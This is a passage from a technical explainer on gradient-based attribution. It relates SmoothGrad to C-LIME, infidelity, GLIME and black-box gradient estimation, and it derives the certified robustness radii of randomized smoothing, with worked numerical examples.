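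It is also uncertain how much of the speckle comes from out-of-range pixels. Zhou and colleagues define a method's "inherent noise" as the probability of drawing such a pixel, so AdaptGrad reduces it by design, but this doesn't establish that the map is more accurate. AdaptGrad also adds less noise to many pixels, which by itself changes what the map shows.

### Which output is smoothed

SmoothGrad needs one fixed output to differentiate. Some code may instead choose the highest-scoring class again for each noisy copy, so the average mixes the gradients of different classes. This average is still the gradient of a smoothed function, because the highest score is a continuous function of the input, but that function is not the score of the class we set out to explain. Suppose that two classes have scores $x$ and $-x$. At $x=0.5$ the first class has the higher score, and its gradient is 1 at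 any noise level. With $\sigma=1$, however, the second class has the higher score for 31% of the noisy copies, which contribute a gradient of −1, so the average is 0.38.

The choice between scores and probabilities matters in the same way. Softmax is nonlinear, so averaging the scores and averaging the probabilities define two different smoothed models. For example, suppose a two-class network gives the first class probability $p(x)=1/(1+e^{-10x})$, and take $10x$ as its score. The score has a gradient of 10, and smoothing leaves it unchanged because the score is linear. At $x=0.5$ the probability has levelled off at 0.993, so its raw gradient is only 0.07. With $\sigma=1$, many noisy copies land near $x=0$, where the probability changes quickly, and its smoothed gradient rises to 0.35. A third option is to average the scores and then convert the result to a probability. In this example that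 returns the original $p(x)$, with its gradient of 0.07.

With one feature, these choices change only the size of the result. With several features and classes they can also change the ranking. The gradient of a softmax probability is

$$\nabla p_c=p_c\Big(\nabla z_c-\sum_k p_k\nabla z_k\Big),$$

where $z_k$ is the score for class $k$ and $p_k$ its probability. A feature that affects only a rival class is therefore absent from the map of $z_c$ but can appear in the map of $p_c$. Noise makes this more likely. An image that the network assigns to one class with near certainty may have noisy copies on which a rival has a substantial probability, and on those copies the features that support the rival enter the average.

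## Getting the same explanation from model outputs alone

Stein's lemma turns an average of gradients into an average of outputs, each multiplied by the noise added to its input. Therefore, someone who can query a model but not differentiate it can, with enough queries, compute the same map as SmoothGrad. Perturbation methods such as LIME also collect outputs at altered inputs. Agarwal and colleagues proved in 2021 that C-LIME, a simplified version of LIME, agrees with SmoothGrad in the limit of many samples. The practical obstacle is the number of queries needed, which grows with the number of input features.

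### The slope of the best linear fit

C-LIME draws inputs $a=x+\epsilon$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\Sigma)$, records the outputs $f(a)$, and fits a linear function to them by ordinary least squares. The slopes of this function are the attribution. With unlimited samples, the fit minimises

$$\mathbb E\big[(f(a)-w\cdot a-b)^2\big]$$

over the slopes $w$ and the intercept $b$. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $b=\mathbb E[f(a)]-w\cdot x$. If we substitute this back, the remaining task is to minimise

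$$\mathbb E\big[(f(a)-\mathbb E[f(a)]-w\cdot\epsilon)^2\big],$$

and setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

$$\Sigma w=\operatorname{cov}(a,f(a)),\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}\operatorname{cov}(a,f(a)).$$

The $i$-th entry of $\operatorname{cov}(a,f(a))$ is the covariance between feature $i$ and the output. With independent noise, $\Sigma=\sigma^2I$, each slope is this covariance divided by $\sigma^2$.

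For noise with covariance $\Sigma$, Stein's lemma gives $\operatorname{cov}(a,f(a))=\Sigma\,\mathbb E[\nabla f(a)]$. Multiplying both sides by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives Theorem 1 of Agarwal and colleagues, which states that the slopes of C-LIME equal the average gradient, which is SmoothGrad. The theorem holds for any invertible $\Sigma$, even if the noise is correlated between features, as long as both methods use the same noise and $f$ satisfies the conditions of Stein's lemma.

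The theorem holds even when the linear fit is poor. For $f(x)=x+0.1\sin(50x)$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the least-squares slope is 1, the same as SmoothGrad, but the line accounts for only two thirds of the variance in the outputs, and the sine term accounts for the rest. The slope is still correct for the smoothed model when the fit is poor, but the poor fit shows that the smoothed gradient leaves out much of what the base model does nearby.

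If $f$ has jumps, as the step function does, the two methods can disagree even in the limit, in which case only C-LIME returns $\nabla f_\sigma$.

The match is also specific to Gaussian noise. Take $f(x)=x^3$ at $x=0$, with noise uniform between −1 and 1. The average gradient is $\mathbb E[3\epsilon^2]=1$, but the least-squares slope is $\mathbb E[\epsilon^4]/\mathbb E[\epsilon^2]=0.6$. Gaussian noise with the same variance gives 1 for both. Averaging gradients gives the gradient of a smoothed model under many kinds of noise, but linear regression recovers that gradient only if the noise is Gaussian.

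### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, arrived at nearly the same regression while looking for a way to grade explanations. They subtract a random perturbation $u$ from the input and compare the change in output that an attribution $\Phi$ predicts with the change that actually occurs:

$$\operatorname{INFD}(\Phi)=\mathbb E\Big[\big(u\cdot\Phi-(f(x)-f(x-u))\big)^2\Big].$$

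They call this quantity infidelity. The attribution that minimises it is again a least-squares solution:

$$\Phi^*=\mathbb E[uu^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb E\big[u\,(f(x)-f(x-u))\big].$$

If $u$ is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\sigma^2I$, the first factor is $1/\sigma^2$. The term with $f(x)$ vanishes because $u$ averages to zero. Substituting $\epsilon=-u$ leaves $\mathbb E[\epsilon f(x+\epsilon)]/\sigma^2$, which is $\nabla f_\sigma(x)$. Infidelity requires the line to pass through the model's output $f(x)$, whereas C-LIME fits the intercept too. Because the noise is centred on $x$, both give the same slope in the limit.

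Yeh and colleagues do not state this case explicitly. They describe the general optimum as "reminiscent of SmoothGrad" applied to Integrated Gradients. They also show that other perturbations lead to other known methods. Tiny changes to one feature at a time give the raw gradient, and removing one feature at a time gives occlusion, which scores each feature by how much the output changes.

A low infidelity under Gaussian noise is not evidence in favour of SmoothGrad, because no attribution can score better on that test, whatever the model. Yeh and colleagues used other perturbations in their experiments. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, the perturbation was the difference between the image and a noisy version of a fixed reference image. Raw gradients had an infidelity of 4.12, SmoothGrad 1.84, and the attribution optimised for that perturbation 0.51.

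The noise in that test is centred on the reference image $x_0$ instead of on $x$, which changes the optimum. With $m=x-x_0$, Stein's lemma gives

$$\Phi^*=\nabla f_\sigma(x_0)+\frac{f(x)-f_\sigma(x_0)-m\cdot\nabla f_\sigma(x_0)}{\sigma^2+\|m\|^2}\;m.$$

The smoothed gradient here is taken at the reference image. If the reference is all zeros, the second term is a multiple of the input image, which may be why Yeh and colleagues found that these maps show the digits so clearly.

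They also ran a small study in which sixteen people saw images with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and had to work out from an explanation whether the model relied on the picture or the caption. The participants were right 88% of the time with the infidelity-optimal attribution, 50% with SmoothGrad and 47% with raw gradients, where guessing would give 50%. However, the infidelity-optimal attribution had an advantage because its perturbations removed one half of the image or the other, which matched the distinction the participants had to make.

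### Local function approximation

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, place eight explanation methods in one framework, which they call local function approximation. Each method fits a linear function $g$ to the model near $x$ and reports its slopes. The methods differ in how they perturb the input and in what they ask $g$ to match:

| How the method alters the input | $g$ matches the gradients | $g$ matches the outputs |
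|---|---|---|
| Adds Gaussian noise | SmoothGrad; raw gradient as $\sigma\to0$ | C-LIME |
| Multiplies the whole input by a random number between 0 and 1 | Integrated Gradients; Gradient × Input as the number approaches 1 | none |
| Switches features off | none | LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion |

Gradient × Input multiplies each feature's value by its gradient. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, which divide a total among contributors using a rule from game theory.

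To match gradients, the framework chooses the $w$ that minimises the average of $\|\nabla f(x+\epsilon)-w\|^2$ over noisy copies of the input. That $w$ is the mean of the gradients, which is exactly SmoothGrad for any finite set of copies. Matching outputs on the same copies gives C-LIME, which agrees with SmoothGrad only in the limit. The framework thus separates two choices that the equivalence theorem combines. The noise determines which smoothed model the explanation describes, and the loss determines how efficiently we estimate that model's gradient.

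One of the paper's supporting claims, that $f$ and $g$ differ only by a constant if their gradients match everywhere the noise can reach, is false for functions with jumps. The lemma of Agarwal and colleagues has the same gap.

Han and colleagues propose choosing a method by testing whether it returns the model's weights when the model is linear. For $f(x)=w\cdot x$, SmoothGrad, C-LIME and the raw gradient return $w$, while the other five methods return $w_ix_i$ for each feature $i$. Han and colleagues confirmed this split on a linear regression trained to predict life expectancy from 20 features. The methods formed the same two clusters with neural networks on the same data. Whether returning $w_ix_i$ is a failure depends on what one wants to know, because $w_ix_i$ measures what the feature contributes relative to zero, whereas $w_i$ measures how the output responds to a change in the feature.

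They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem, under which an explanation that fits one neighbourhood well must fit some other neighbourhood badly, unless the model is linear. For example, the raw gradient of $\max(0,x)$ at $x=0.5$ gives the line $y=x$, which is exact between 0 and 1 but wrong by 1 at $x=-1$. The proof likewise takes the worst-fitting input and stretches the neighbourhood to reach it, so it does not show that the fit is bad at distances that matter in practice.

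In their experiments, they altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how far the prediction moved. The methods that return $w_ix_i$ for a linear model did best when they set features to zero, while SmoothGrad and the raw gradient did best when they added Gaussian noise. A benchmark that deletes features therefore tends to favour methods built on deletion. This may have lowered signed SmoothGrad's scores in the tests by Hooker and colleagues, who replaced pixels with a constant, although they also retrained the network.

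### GLIME and LIME's instability

Tan, Tian and Li (2023) generalise LIME in *GLIME* by letting the user choose how to sample altered inputs. With Gaussian noise, squared error, equal weights and no penalty, their framework reduces to C-LIME, and they give another proof that C-LIME is equivalent to SmoothGrad. Their main addition is to explain why LIME gives different answers each time it runs.

LIME keeps or removes each image patch with equal probability, and a sample's weight falls quickly with the number of missing patches. With 20 patches and LIME's default weighting width of 0.25, a sample that lacks half of them has a weight of about $10^{-70}$, and a sample that lacks one has a weight of about $10^{-7}$. Only about two samples in 100,000 lack at most one patch, and LIME draws 1,000 samples by default. Because the samples have almost no weight, the regression's ridge penalty dominates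 and pushes every coefficient towards zero. The small coefficients that remain depend on which samples LIME drew.

Tan and colleagues draw nearby samples more often instead of weighting them. With unlimited samples, this gives the same answer once the penalty is rescaled. On ImageNet, they compared the 20 highest-scored patches from runs with different random seeds. Even with more than 2,000 samples, two LIME runs shared only about 40% of the patches that either had selected. Two versions of GLIME, one with reweighted masks and one with Gaussian noise, were stable with 200 to 400 samples.

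The stability of reweighted masks at a width of 0.25 is not an improvement if the experiment followed the paper's formula. Under that formula, each patch disappears with probability $1/(1+e^{16})$, about one in nine million, so four hundred samples would almost certainly all be copies of the original image. Ridge regression on identical samples gives every patch the same score, which is perfectly stable but contains no information. This objection does not apply to the Gaussian version.

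### Where standard LIME departs from SmoothGrad

The equivalence theorem covers C-LIME, which leaves out several parts of the LIME that people actually use. Some matter much more than others.

The largest difference is that LIME switches features on and off instead of adding noise to them. For a linear model, the coefficient of a patch is the sum of $w_i(x_i-r_i)$ over its pixels, where $r_i$ is the value that replaces pixel $i$. If the replacement is black, a black patch gets a score of zero even when the model would respond strongly to brightening it. For a nonlinear model, the outputs with a feature on and off may reveal little about how the model behaves near $x$. For example, $f(x)=\sin(\pi x)$ is 0 at $x=1$ and $x=0$, so LIME with a reference of 0 gives a coefficient of 0, while the smoothed gradient at $x=1$ with $\sigma=0.1$ is about −3. Han and colleagues use a similar sine function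 to argue against on/off masks for continuous inputs.

By default, LIME's code for tabular data also discretises numerical features. It sorts their values into bins and fits the linear model to indicators for the bins, so a coefficient describes the effect of being in one range rather than another. Agarwal and colleagues leave this step out, so their theorem doesn't cover it.

A regression with distance weights can still match SmoothGrad. Suppose we draw Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and weight each sample by $e^{-\|\epsilon\|^2/2\tau^2}$. The product of two Gaussians is another Gaussian, so the weighted regression has the same limit as C-LIME with variance $1/(1/\sigma^2+1/\tau^2)$. If $\tau=\sigma$, the effective noise level is $\sigma/\sqrt2$. The explanation becomes more local but is still the gradient of a Gaussian-smoothed model. If the weights have another shape,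 the effective noise is non-Gaussian, and the least-squares slope may no longer equal the average gradient.

Regularisation changes the formula in a simple way. Agarwal and colleagues show that a ridge penalty of strength $\lambda$ gives

$$w=(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\operatorname{cov}(a,f(a)).$$

When $\Sigma=\sigma^2I$, every entry shrinks by the same factor, $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$, so the ranking of the features stays the same. But with $\sigma=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$, each entry is about 1% of its unpenalised value, so a small error in the estimate could reorder the features. With correlated noise, the penalty shrinks some directions more than others, so the ranking can change even in the limit.

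The original LIME can also select $K$ features before fitting. With independent noise and unlimited samples, the selected features keep their C-LIME slopes and the other slopes become zero.

The theorem doesn't cover SHAP or Integrated Gradients, which Agarwal and colleagues leave to future work. Han and colleagues describe these methods in a common framework, but their outputs can still differ. For $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point $(2,1)$, SmoothGrad returns $(1,2)$ at every noise level. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, measured from a reference of zero, both return $(1,1)$. Those scores add up to the output, 2, and are equal because neither feature has any effect without the other.

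### How many samples each route needs

A gradient contains $d$ numbers, one for each feature, while an output is a single number. According to *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), gradient methods need one or a few forward and backward passes, while perturbation methods need a number of model queries at least proportional to $d$.

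For a linear model $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$, we can compare the sample counts exactly. The gradient is $w$ everywhere, so SmoothGrad is correct after one sample. Least squares must solve for $d+1$ unknowns, the $d$ slopes and the intercept, and recovers them exactly from $d+1$ samples in general position, meaning that no sample is redundant.

The plain average suggested by Stein's lemma is much less efficient. Even if we first subtract $f(x)$ from every output, each sample contributes $\epsilon(\epsilon\cdot w)/\sigma^2$. This has the correct mean, $w$, but its mean squared error is $(d+1)\|w\|^2$. After $n$ samples the relative error is therefore

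$$\sqrt{\frac{d+1}{n}}.$$

Without the subtraction there is further error, which grows with the size of $f(x)$. For the feature counts in the experiments of Agarwal and colleagues and for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the numbers of samples are:

| Features $d$ | Gradients, exact | Least squares, exact | Plain average, 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 300 |
| 11 | 1 | 12 | 1,200 |
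| 15 | 1 | 16 | 1,600 |
| 150,528 | 1 | 150,529 | about 15 million |

Least squares needs fewer queries but more computation and memory. For the image, the matrix of samples has about 23 billion entries, which take up 90 gigabytes in single precision. Stopping early doesn't help much. With 1,000 samples, the minimum-norm slopes that fit the data still have a relative error above 99%, because the random directions cover less than 1% of the dimensions.

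Research on derivative-free optimisation shows the same contrast. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and colleagues, 2019) compares finite differences, linear interpolation and Gaussian smoothing as ways to estimate a gradient from function values. *Linear interpolation gives better gradients than Gaussian smoothing in derivative-free optimization* (2019) shows that, for the same number of samples, averaging over Gaussian noise is less accurate than solving for the linear function through the sampled points. However, these comparisons measure accuracy against the raw gradient. Finite differences with tiny steps would reproduce the speckle that SmoothGrad is meant to remove, so estimating $\nabla f_\sigma$ requires sampling at the scale of $\sigma$.

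For nonlinear models, one gradient is no longer enough, but the number needed barely depends on the dimension. Suppose the gradient is never longer than $G$. Proposition 1 of Agarwal and colleagues says that SmoothGrad is within a distance $\eta$ of its limit, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

$$n\ge C\Big(\frac{G}{\eta}\Big)^2\ln\frac d\delta$$

for some constant $C$. The error still shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, and a thousandfold increase in the number of features adds only a little to the number of samples. The proof in the paper treats each feature separately, which would really cost an extra factor of $d$. But the proposition is correct, and a standard inequality for averages of bounded vectors gives it without even the $\ln d$.

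Theorem 3 is the counterpart for C-LIME. It assumes outputs between −1 and 1 and requires

$$n\ge C\,\frac{d\ln(d/\delta)}{\min\!\big(\eta\sigma^2,\ \eta\sigma^3/\|x\|,\ \|x\|,\ 1/\sigma^2\big)^2}.$$

The number of samples grows slightly faster than the number of features and becomes very large when $\sigma$ is very small or very large.

The bound should not depend on $\|x\|$, since moving the origin does not change a slope. The dependence arises because the proof uses a linear fit without an intercept, which differs from the C-LIME of Theorem 1. If $f$ is always 1 and there is a single feature, the fit without an intercept has slope $x/(\sigma^2+x^2)$, while the C-LIME of Theorem 1 gives the correct slope of 0. Agarwal and colleagues note that centring the inputs makes the intercept unnecessary, but centring also sets $\|x\|$ to zero, which makes the bound infinite. The growth with $d$ is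 real for the plain average with bounded outputs, whose typical error is at most $\sqrt{d/n}/\sigma$.

### The experiments of Agarwal and colleagues

Agarwal and colleagues tested their theory on three classification tasks: simulated data with two features, financial records of Polish companies with 15 features, and online shopping sessions with 11. They removed all categorical features because the theory needs continuous ones. For each task they trained a network with two layers of ten ELU units.

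They computed SmoothGrad and C-LIME explanations for every test example with $\sigma=1$ and measured the distance between the two. On all three datasets, the distance fell as they used more perturbations, and it had largely levelled off by about 100 perturbations, far fewer than the bounds require.

For stability, they compared each example's explanation with those of ten slightly altered copies and recorded the largest difference. SmoothGrad settled at about 200 perturbations. C-LIME took longer and levelled off at a larger difference. This measurement combines two effects, the true change in the smoothed gradient and the sampling error of each estimate, so C-LIME's higher sampling error could account for the gap. (In the limit the two methods are the same function of the input, and the paper also bounds how fast it can change.)

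Both methods converged faster with less noise, although Theorem 3 predicts that C-LIME needs more samples as $\sigma$ approaches zero. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to their worst-case analysis. A more specific reason may be that the least-squares error shrinks with $\sigma$. With $n$ well above $d$, this error is roughly $s\sqrt{d/n}/\sigma$, where $s$ is the typical distance between the outputs and the fitted line. A smooth network is almost linear at small scales, so $s$ shrinks roughly as $\sigma^2$ and the error falls in proportion to $\sigma$. The plain average's error doesn't shrink this way, because it also includes the linear part of the output. The least-squares error may not shrink this way either for ReLU networks whose slopes change over very short distances.

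A less accurate network, which they stopped training at 86% accuracy instead of 96%, made both methods converge more slowly.

These experiments confirm the theorem but give little idea of how many perturbations an image would need. With 15 features, the regression has 16 unknowns, and 100 perturbations is about six times as many. The same ratio for a 224 × 224 colour image would take about 940,000 perturbations. The networks were also tiny and smooth, unlike large ReLU networks.

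### When outputs are all there is

Estimating gradients from queries is normally worthwhile only when the network's weights are unavailable or it can't be differentiated. Cai and Wunder (2023), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, note that a model's owner may withhold internal access for safety reasons. They propose GEEX, which estimates gradient-like explanations from queries alone, and report that on images it outperformed other black-box methods and was competitive with methods that had full access. *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* (2024) notes that a single non-differentiable component is enough to block backpropagation through the whole model. Its method estimates the gradient at each noisy copy from outputs and passes the estimates to ordinary gradient methods. If those estimates themselves use Gaussian noise with standard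 deviation $\tau$, then running SmoothGrad on them smooths $f$ twice, with a combined standard deviation of $\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$.

For high-dimensional inputs, *Forward Learning* computes its estimates in blocks. Another option is to reduce the number of unknowns. If we divide an image into 50 segments and add one shared random value to all the pixels in a segment, the regression has only 51 unknowns, which are the 50 segment slopes and an intercept. Each slope is the sum of the gradients of the segment's pixels, averaged over this coarser noise. It differs from the sum of the segment's SmoothGrad scores because noise that shifts whole segments smooths the model in only 50 directions. This method needs fewer model queries, but it explains a different smoothed model and cannot show detail within a segment.

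Some services return only the predicted class. C-LIME can estimate the gradient of the vote share from these labels, but SmoothGrad cannot. This works only if some noisy copies change class. If the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance $r$ from the input, the share of copies that cross it is $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$, which is 2.3% when $r=2\sigma$ but only about one in 32,000 when $r=4\sigma$. At $4\sigma$, 1,000 queries will usually all return the same label, and the regression will give every feature a score of zero.

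## How Gaussian smoothing limits changes in predictions and gradients

If nearly all noisy copies of an input get the same label, a small enough change to the input cannot change the majority label. Randomized smoothing relies on a proof of this, which uses a limit on the size of the gradient of the smoothed model $f_\sigma$. SmoothGrad estimates this same gradient. A similar argument limits how fast a SmoothGrad map can change as the input changes.

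### The steepest possible slope

Suppose the output of $f$ always lies between 0 and 1, as with a softmax probability or a value that is 1 when the classifier picks a certain class and 0 otherwise. Let $p=f_\sigma(x)$ be the average output of $f$ over noisy copies of $x$.

Choose a direction $u$ of length 1, and let $Z=u\cdot\epsilon/\sigma$ be the noise along that direction in units of $\sigma$, so that $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The output form of Stein's lemma, which works even for functions with jumps, gives the slope of $f_\sigma$ in this direction:

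$$u\cdot\nabla f_\sigma(x)=\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb E[Z f(x+\epsilon)].$$

For a given $p$, the right-hand side is largest when $f$ is 1 on the noisy copies with the highest $Z$ and 0 on the rest. Under any other arrangement, we could raise the average by moving some of the output from a copy with a lower $Z$ to one with a higher $Z$. The best arrangement sets $f=1$ wherever $Z\ge-\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $p$. The average is then

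$$\int_{-\Phi^{-1}(p)}^{\infty}z\,\phi(z)\,dz=\phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)),$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. The same limit applies in every direction, including that of the gradient itself, so

$$\|\nabla f_\sigma(x)\|\le\frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(p))}{\sigma}.$$

| Average output $p$ | $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ | Largest possible gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | $0.40/\sigma$ |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | $0.18/\sigma$ |
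| 0.99 | 2.33 | $0.027/\sigma$ |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | $0.0034/\sigma$ |

If we run SmoothGrad on a softmax probability, the map's norm can be about fifteen times larger when the average probability is 0.5 than when it is 0.99. Differences in raw scores between two images may therefore reflect the smoothed model's confidence about each one.

### From slope to radius

The limit shrinks as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, and $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches the scale there by exactly the same factor. By the chain rule,

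$$\nabla\,\Phi^{-1}(f_\sigma(x))=\frac{\nabla f_\sigma(x)}{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(f_\sigma(x)))},$$

which is never longer than $1/\sigma$. If we move the input in a straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$ and add up the changes along the way, $\Phi^{-1}(f_\sigma)$ changes by at most $\|\delta\|/\sigma$.

Now let $f$ be the vote for one class at a time. Suppose the most common class gets a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up gets $p_B$. Moving the input by $\delta$ lowers $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ by at most $\|\delta\|/\sigma$ and raises $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ by at most the same amount. The runner-up can't catch up until the two changes together close the gap, so the majority class stays the same for every perturbation shorter than

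$$R=\frac\sigma2\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

This is the radius given by Cohen and colleagues. With $p_A=0.9$, $p_B=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the radius is $0.25\times(1.28+1.28)=0.64$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of this length could change one value by 163 of the 255 brightness levels, or a thousand values by 5 levels each. On a 224 × 224 colour image, the random noise has a typical length of $0.5\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx194$, about 300 times the radius.

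Cohen and colleagues proved the result differently, by finding the classifier that would lose the most votes between $x$ and $x+\delta$. The argument through the slope of $\Phi^{-1}(f_\sigma)$ comes from *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019). Cohen and colleagues also credit *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019), which extended the guarantee to any function with values between 0 and 1 and used it to certify saliency maps. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) applied the radius to individual pixels of a map.

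Using the $\Phi^{-1}$ scale gives a larger radius. If we instead assumed the steepest slope in the table, $0.40/\sigma$, along the whole path, the radius in the example would be 0.50, and no radius could ever exceed $1.25\sigma$. Salman and colleagues also prove a simple bound like this, but with a slope of $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma\approx0.80/\sigma$, because their proof uses only the fact that $f$ lies between −1 and 1. They remark that their two bounds give the same guarantee when the top class has a small lead, but with the constant they state, the simple bound gives at most half the radius. This error doesn't affect their main result, and the larger constant is the right one for SmoothGrad maps because derivatives can be negative.

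No one can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone. Suppose the base classifier has a flat decision boundary at distance 0.64 from the input. With $\sigma=0.5$, 90% of the noisy copies land on the same side as the input, so the certified radius is exactly the distance to the boundary. Cohen and colleagues show that the certified radius equals this distance for every two-class linear classifier, and that smoothing such a classifier doesn't change its predictions.

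In practice, the vote shares are estimates. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and computed a lower confidence bound on $p_A$ with a 0.1% chance of error, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Because this bound stays below 1 even when the vote is unanimous, the largest radius they could certify was about $3.8\sigma$. With the 50 copies typical of SmoothGrad, it would be about $1.1\sigma$.

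Their smoothed ImageNet classifier with $\sigma=0.25$ was correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 on 49% of test images. With $\sigma=1$, they certified 12% at a radius of 3, but accuracy without any attack was only 44%. Salman and colleagues raised the figure at radius 0.5 to 56% by training on inputs designed to fool the smoothed classifier. More images can be certified under a weaker guarantee, which only requires the correct label to stay among the top five. In *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019) certified 62.8% of images this way at a radius of 0.5.

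### Votes, probabilities and logits

Randomized smoothing and SmoothGrad usually use different outputs of the network. A certified classifier averages votes, which jump like the step function, so we have to estimate the gradient of the vote share from outputs.

SmoothGrad usually averages gradients of logits, the scores before softmax. A logit has no fixed range, so the limit on the gradient doesn't apply. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten leaves every decision the same but makes every SmoothGrad map ten times longer, so the length of such a map doesn't measure how far the input is from a change of class.

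Softmax probabilities are bounded and differentiable. The slope argument applies to them unchanged and certifies a classifier that picks the class with the highest average probability. The certified radius can differ a lot from the one for votes. For example, if a two-class network gives the first class a probability of 0.7 at every noisy copy, the vote is unanimous and its exact radius is infinite, but the average probability of 0.7 gives a radius of only $0.52\sigma$.

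A more important difference is that SmoothGrad users still take the prediction from the base model $f$. The radius applies only to the majority vote over noisy copies of the input, and $f$ itself may change its prediction after a much smaller perturbation.

Randomized smoothing and SmoothGrad also tend to use different base models. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with added Gaussian noise, because a network trained only on clean images may not recognise noisy ones. SmoothGrad users normally explain a network they already have. If that network wasn't trained on noisy images, the smoothed model may be a poor classifier, although its gradient is still well defined.

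To attack a smoothed classifier, Salman and colleagues tried both ways of estimating its gradient. Differentiating through the softmax probabilities of the noisy copies gave their strongest attacks, which kept improving up to about 128 copies. To compute the loss, they averaged the probabilities and then took the logarithm. Cohen and colleagues had earlier averaged the losses of the individual copies, which amounts to attacking a different function, and found that attack ineffective. The output form of Stein's lemma is unbiased and works for hard votes, but it produced weak attacks. Salman and colleagues suspect that its variance is too high, which is consistent with the many samples the plain average needs in high dimensions.

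Averaging gradients can also be very inaccurate when the network is differentiable but very steep. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives an example, adapted here to 50 noisy copies. Suppose the derivative for some feature is 100 on 1% of noisy copies and 0 on the others, so the true average is 1. With 50 copies, the chance that none lands on the steep part is 61%, and SmoothGrad then returns 0. If exactly one does, it returns 2. As the steep part becomes narrower and steeper, the function approaches a step, and the number of copies needed for an accurate estimate grows without limit.

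### Using the gradient to enlarge the radius

The radius of Cohen and colleagues is exact when the decision boundary is flat, which is also when the gradient of the vote share reaches its maximum length. If the measured gradient is shorter, the boundary is not flat, and the certified radius should grow.

Levine and colleagues worked out by how much. The worst case becomes a slab, in which the top class wins between two parallel boundaries and loses outside them. Let the boundaries lie at distances $a\sigma$ and $b\sigma$ on either side of the input, with $b$ the smaller. The vote share and the gradient determine the two distances:

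$$\Phi(a)+\Phi(b)-1=p,\qquad \phi(b)-\phi(a)=\sigma\|\nabla f_\sigma(x)\|.$$

Moving the input a distance $r\sigma$ towards the nearer boundary lowers the vote share to $\Phi(b-r)-\Phi(-a-r)$. The new radius is the distance at which the share falls to one half.

For $p=0.9$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the radius is 0.64 if the gradient is as long as possible, 0.71 if it is half as long, and 0.82 if it is zero. The gain in the zero-gradient case, which is the most favourable, depends strongly on the vote share:

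| Vote share of the top class | Radius from the share alone | Radius with a gradient of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $0.25\sigma$ | $0.68\sigma$ |
| 0.9 | $1.28\sigma$ | $1.64\sigma$ |
| 0.99 | $2.33\sigma$ | $2.58\sigma$ |

A gradient of zero helps so little at high vote shares because the losing regions can balance without surrounding the input. Two regions on opposite sides are enough. Each then holds half of the losing votes, so the radius is close to what Cohen's formula gives for half as many losing votes. Levine and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a larger radius from the vote share and the gradient alone, and they call this a "fundamental negative result".

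Having to estimate the gradient removes much of the gain. A valid certificate needs an upper confidence bound on the gradient's length, and the number of samples the paper's estimator needs grows in proportion to the number of features. Even on handwritten digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, which have only 49 features, using the gradient brought no significant improvement until the test used ten million noisy copies per image.

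They therefore proposed dipole smoothing, an alternative that needs less computation and queries the classifier at pairs of points, $x+\epsilon$ and $x-\epsilon$. If the classifier predicts something other than the top class at both points, the regions where it does so lie on opposite sides of the input, and a single perturbation can't move towards both. The number of pairs needed doesn't depend directly on the number of features. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, dipole smoothing gave modest improvements, especially with a million copies per image. The gains were mostly for images whose radius was already small. Where the radius was already large, the extra estimation error sometimes reduced it, typically by less than 1%.

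Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) independently found the same radius in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, along with an estimator whose sample count grows only with the square root of the number of features. They also used the gradient's direction, because the certified region extends furthest along the gradient, where the vote share rises, and least in the opposite direction. The usual radius depends only on the worst direction, so it leaves out most of the additional certified region.

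This explains why, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they report small gains for the usual radius but significant ones for perturbations confined to one colour channel and for perturbations measured by the sum of absolute pixel changes (the $\ell_1$ norm). The certified region is convex, so to certify a limit on that sum we only need to check the corners, where the entire change is in one pixel value. If the gradient is spread over many pixels, the directions to these corners are all nearly perpendicular to it, well away from the worst direction.

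When the gradient has the largest possible norm, the distance to the nearest boundary still equals the radius that Cohen and colleagues certify. But only a flat boundary can produce such a gradient, so the certified region grows to include everything on the input's side of that boundary and has infinite volume.

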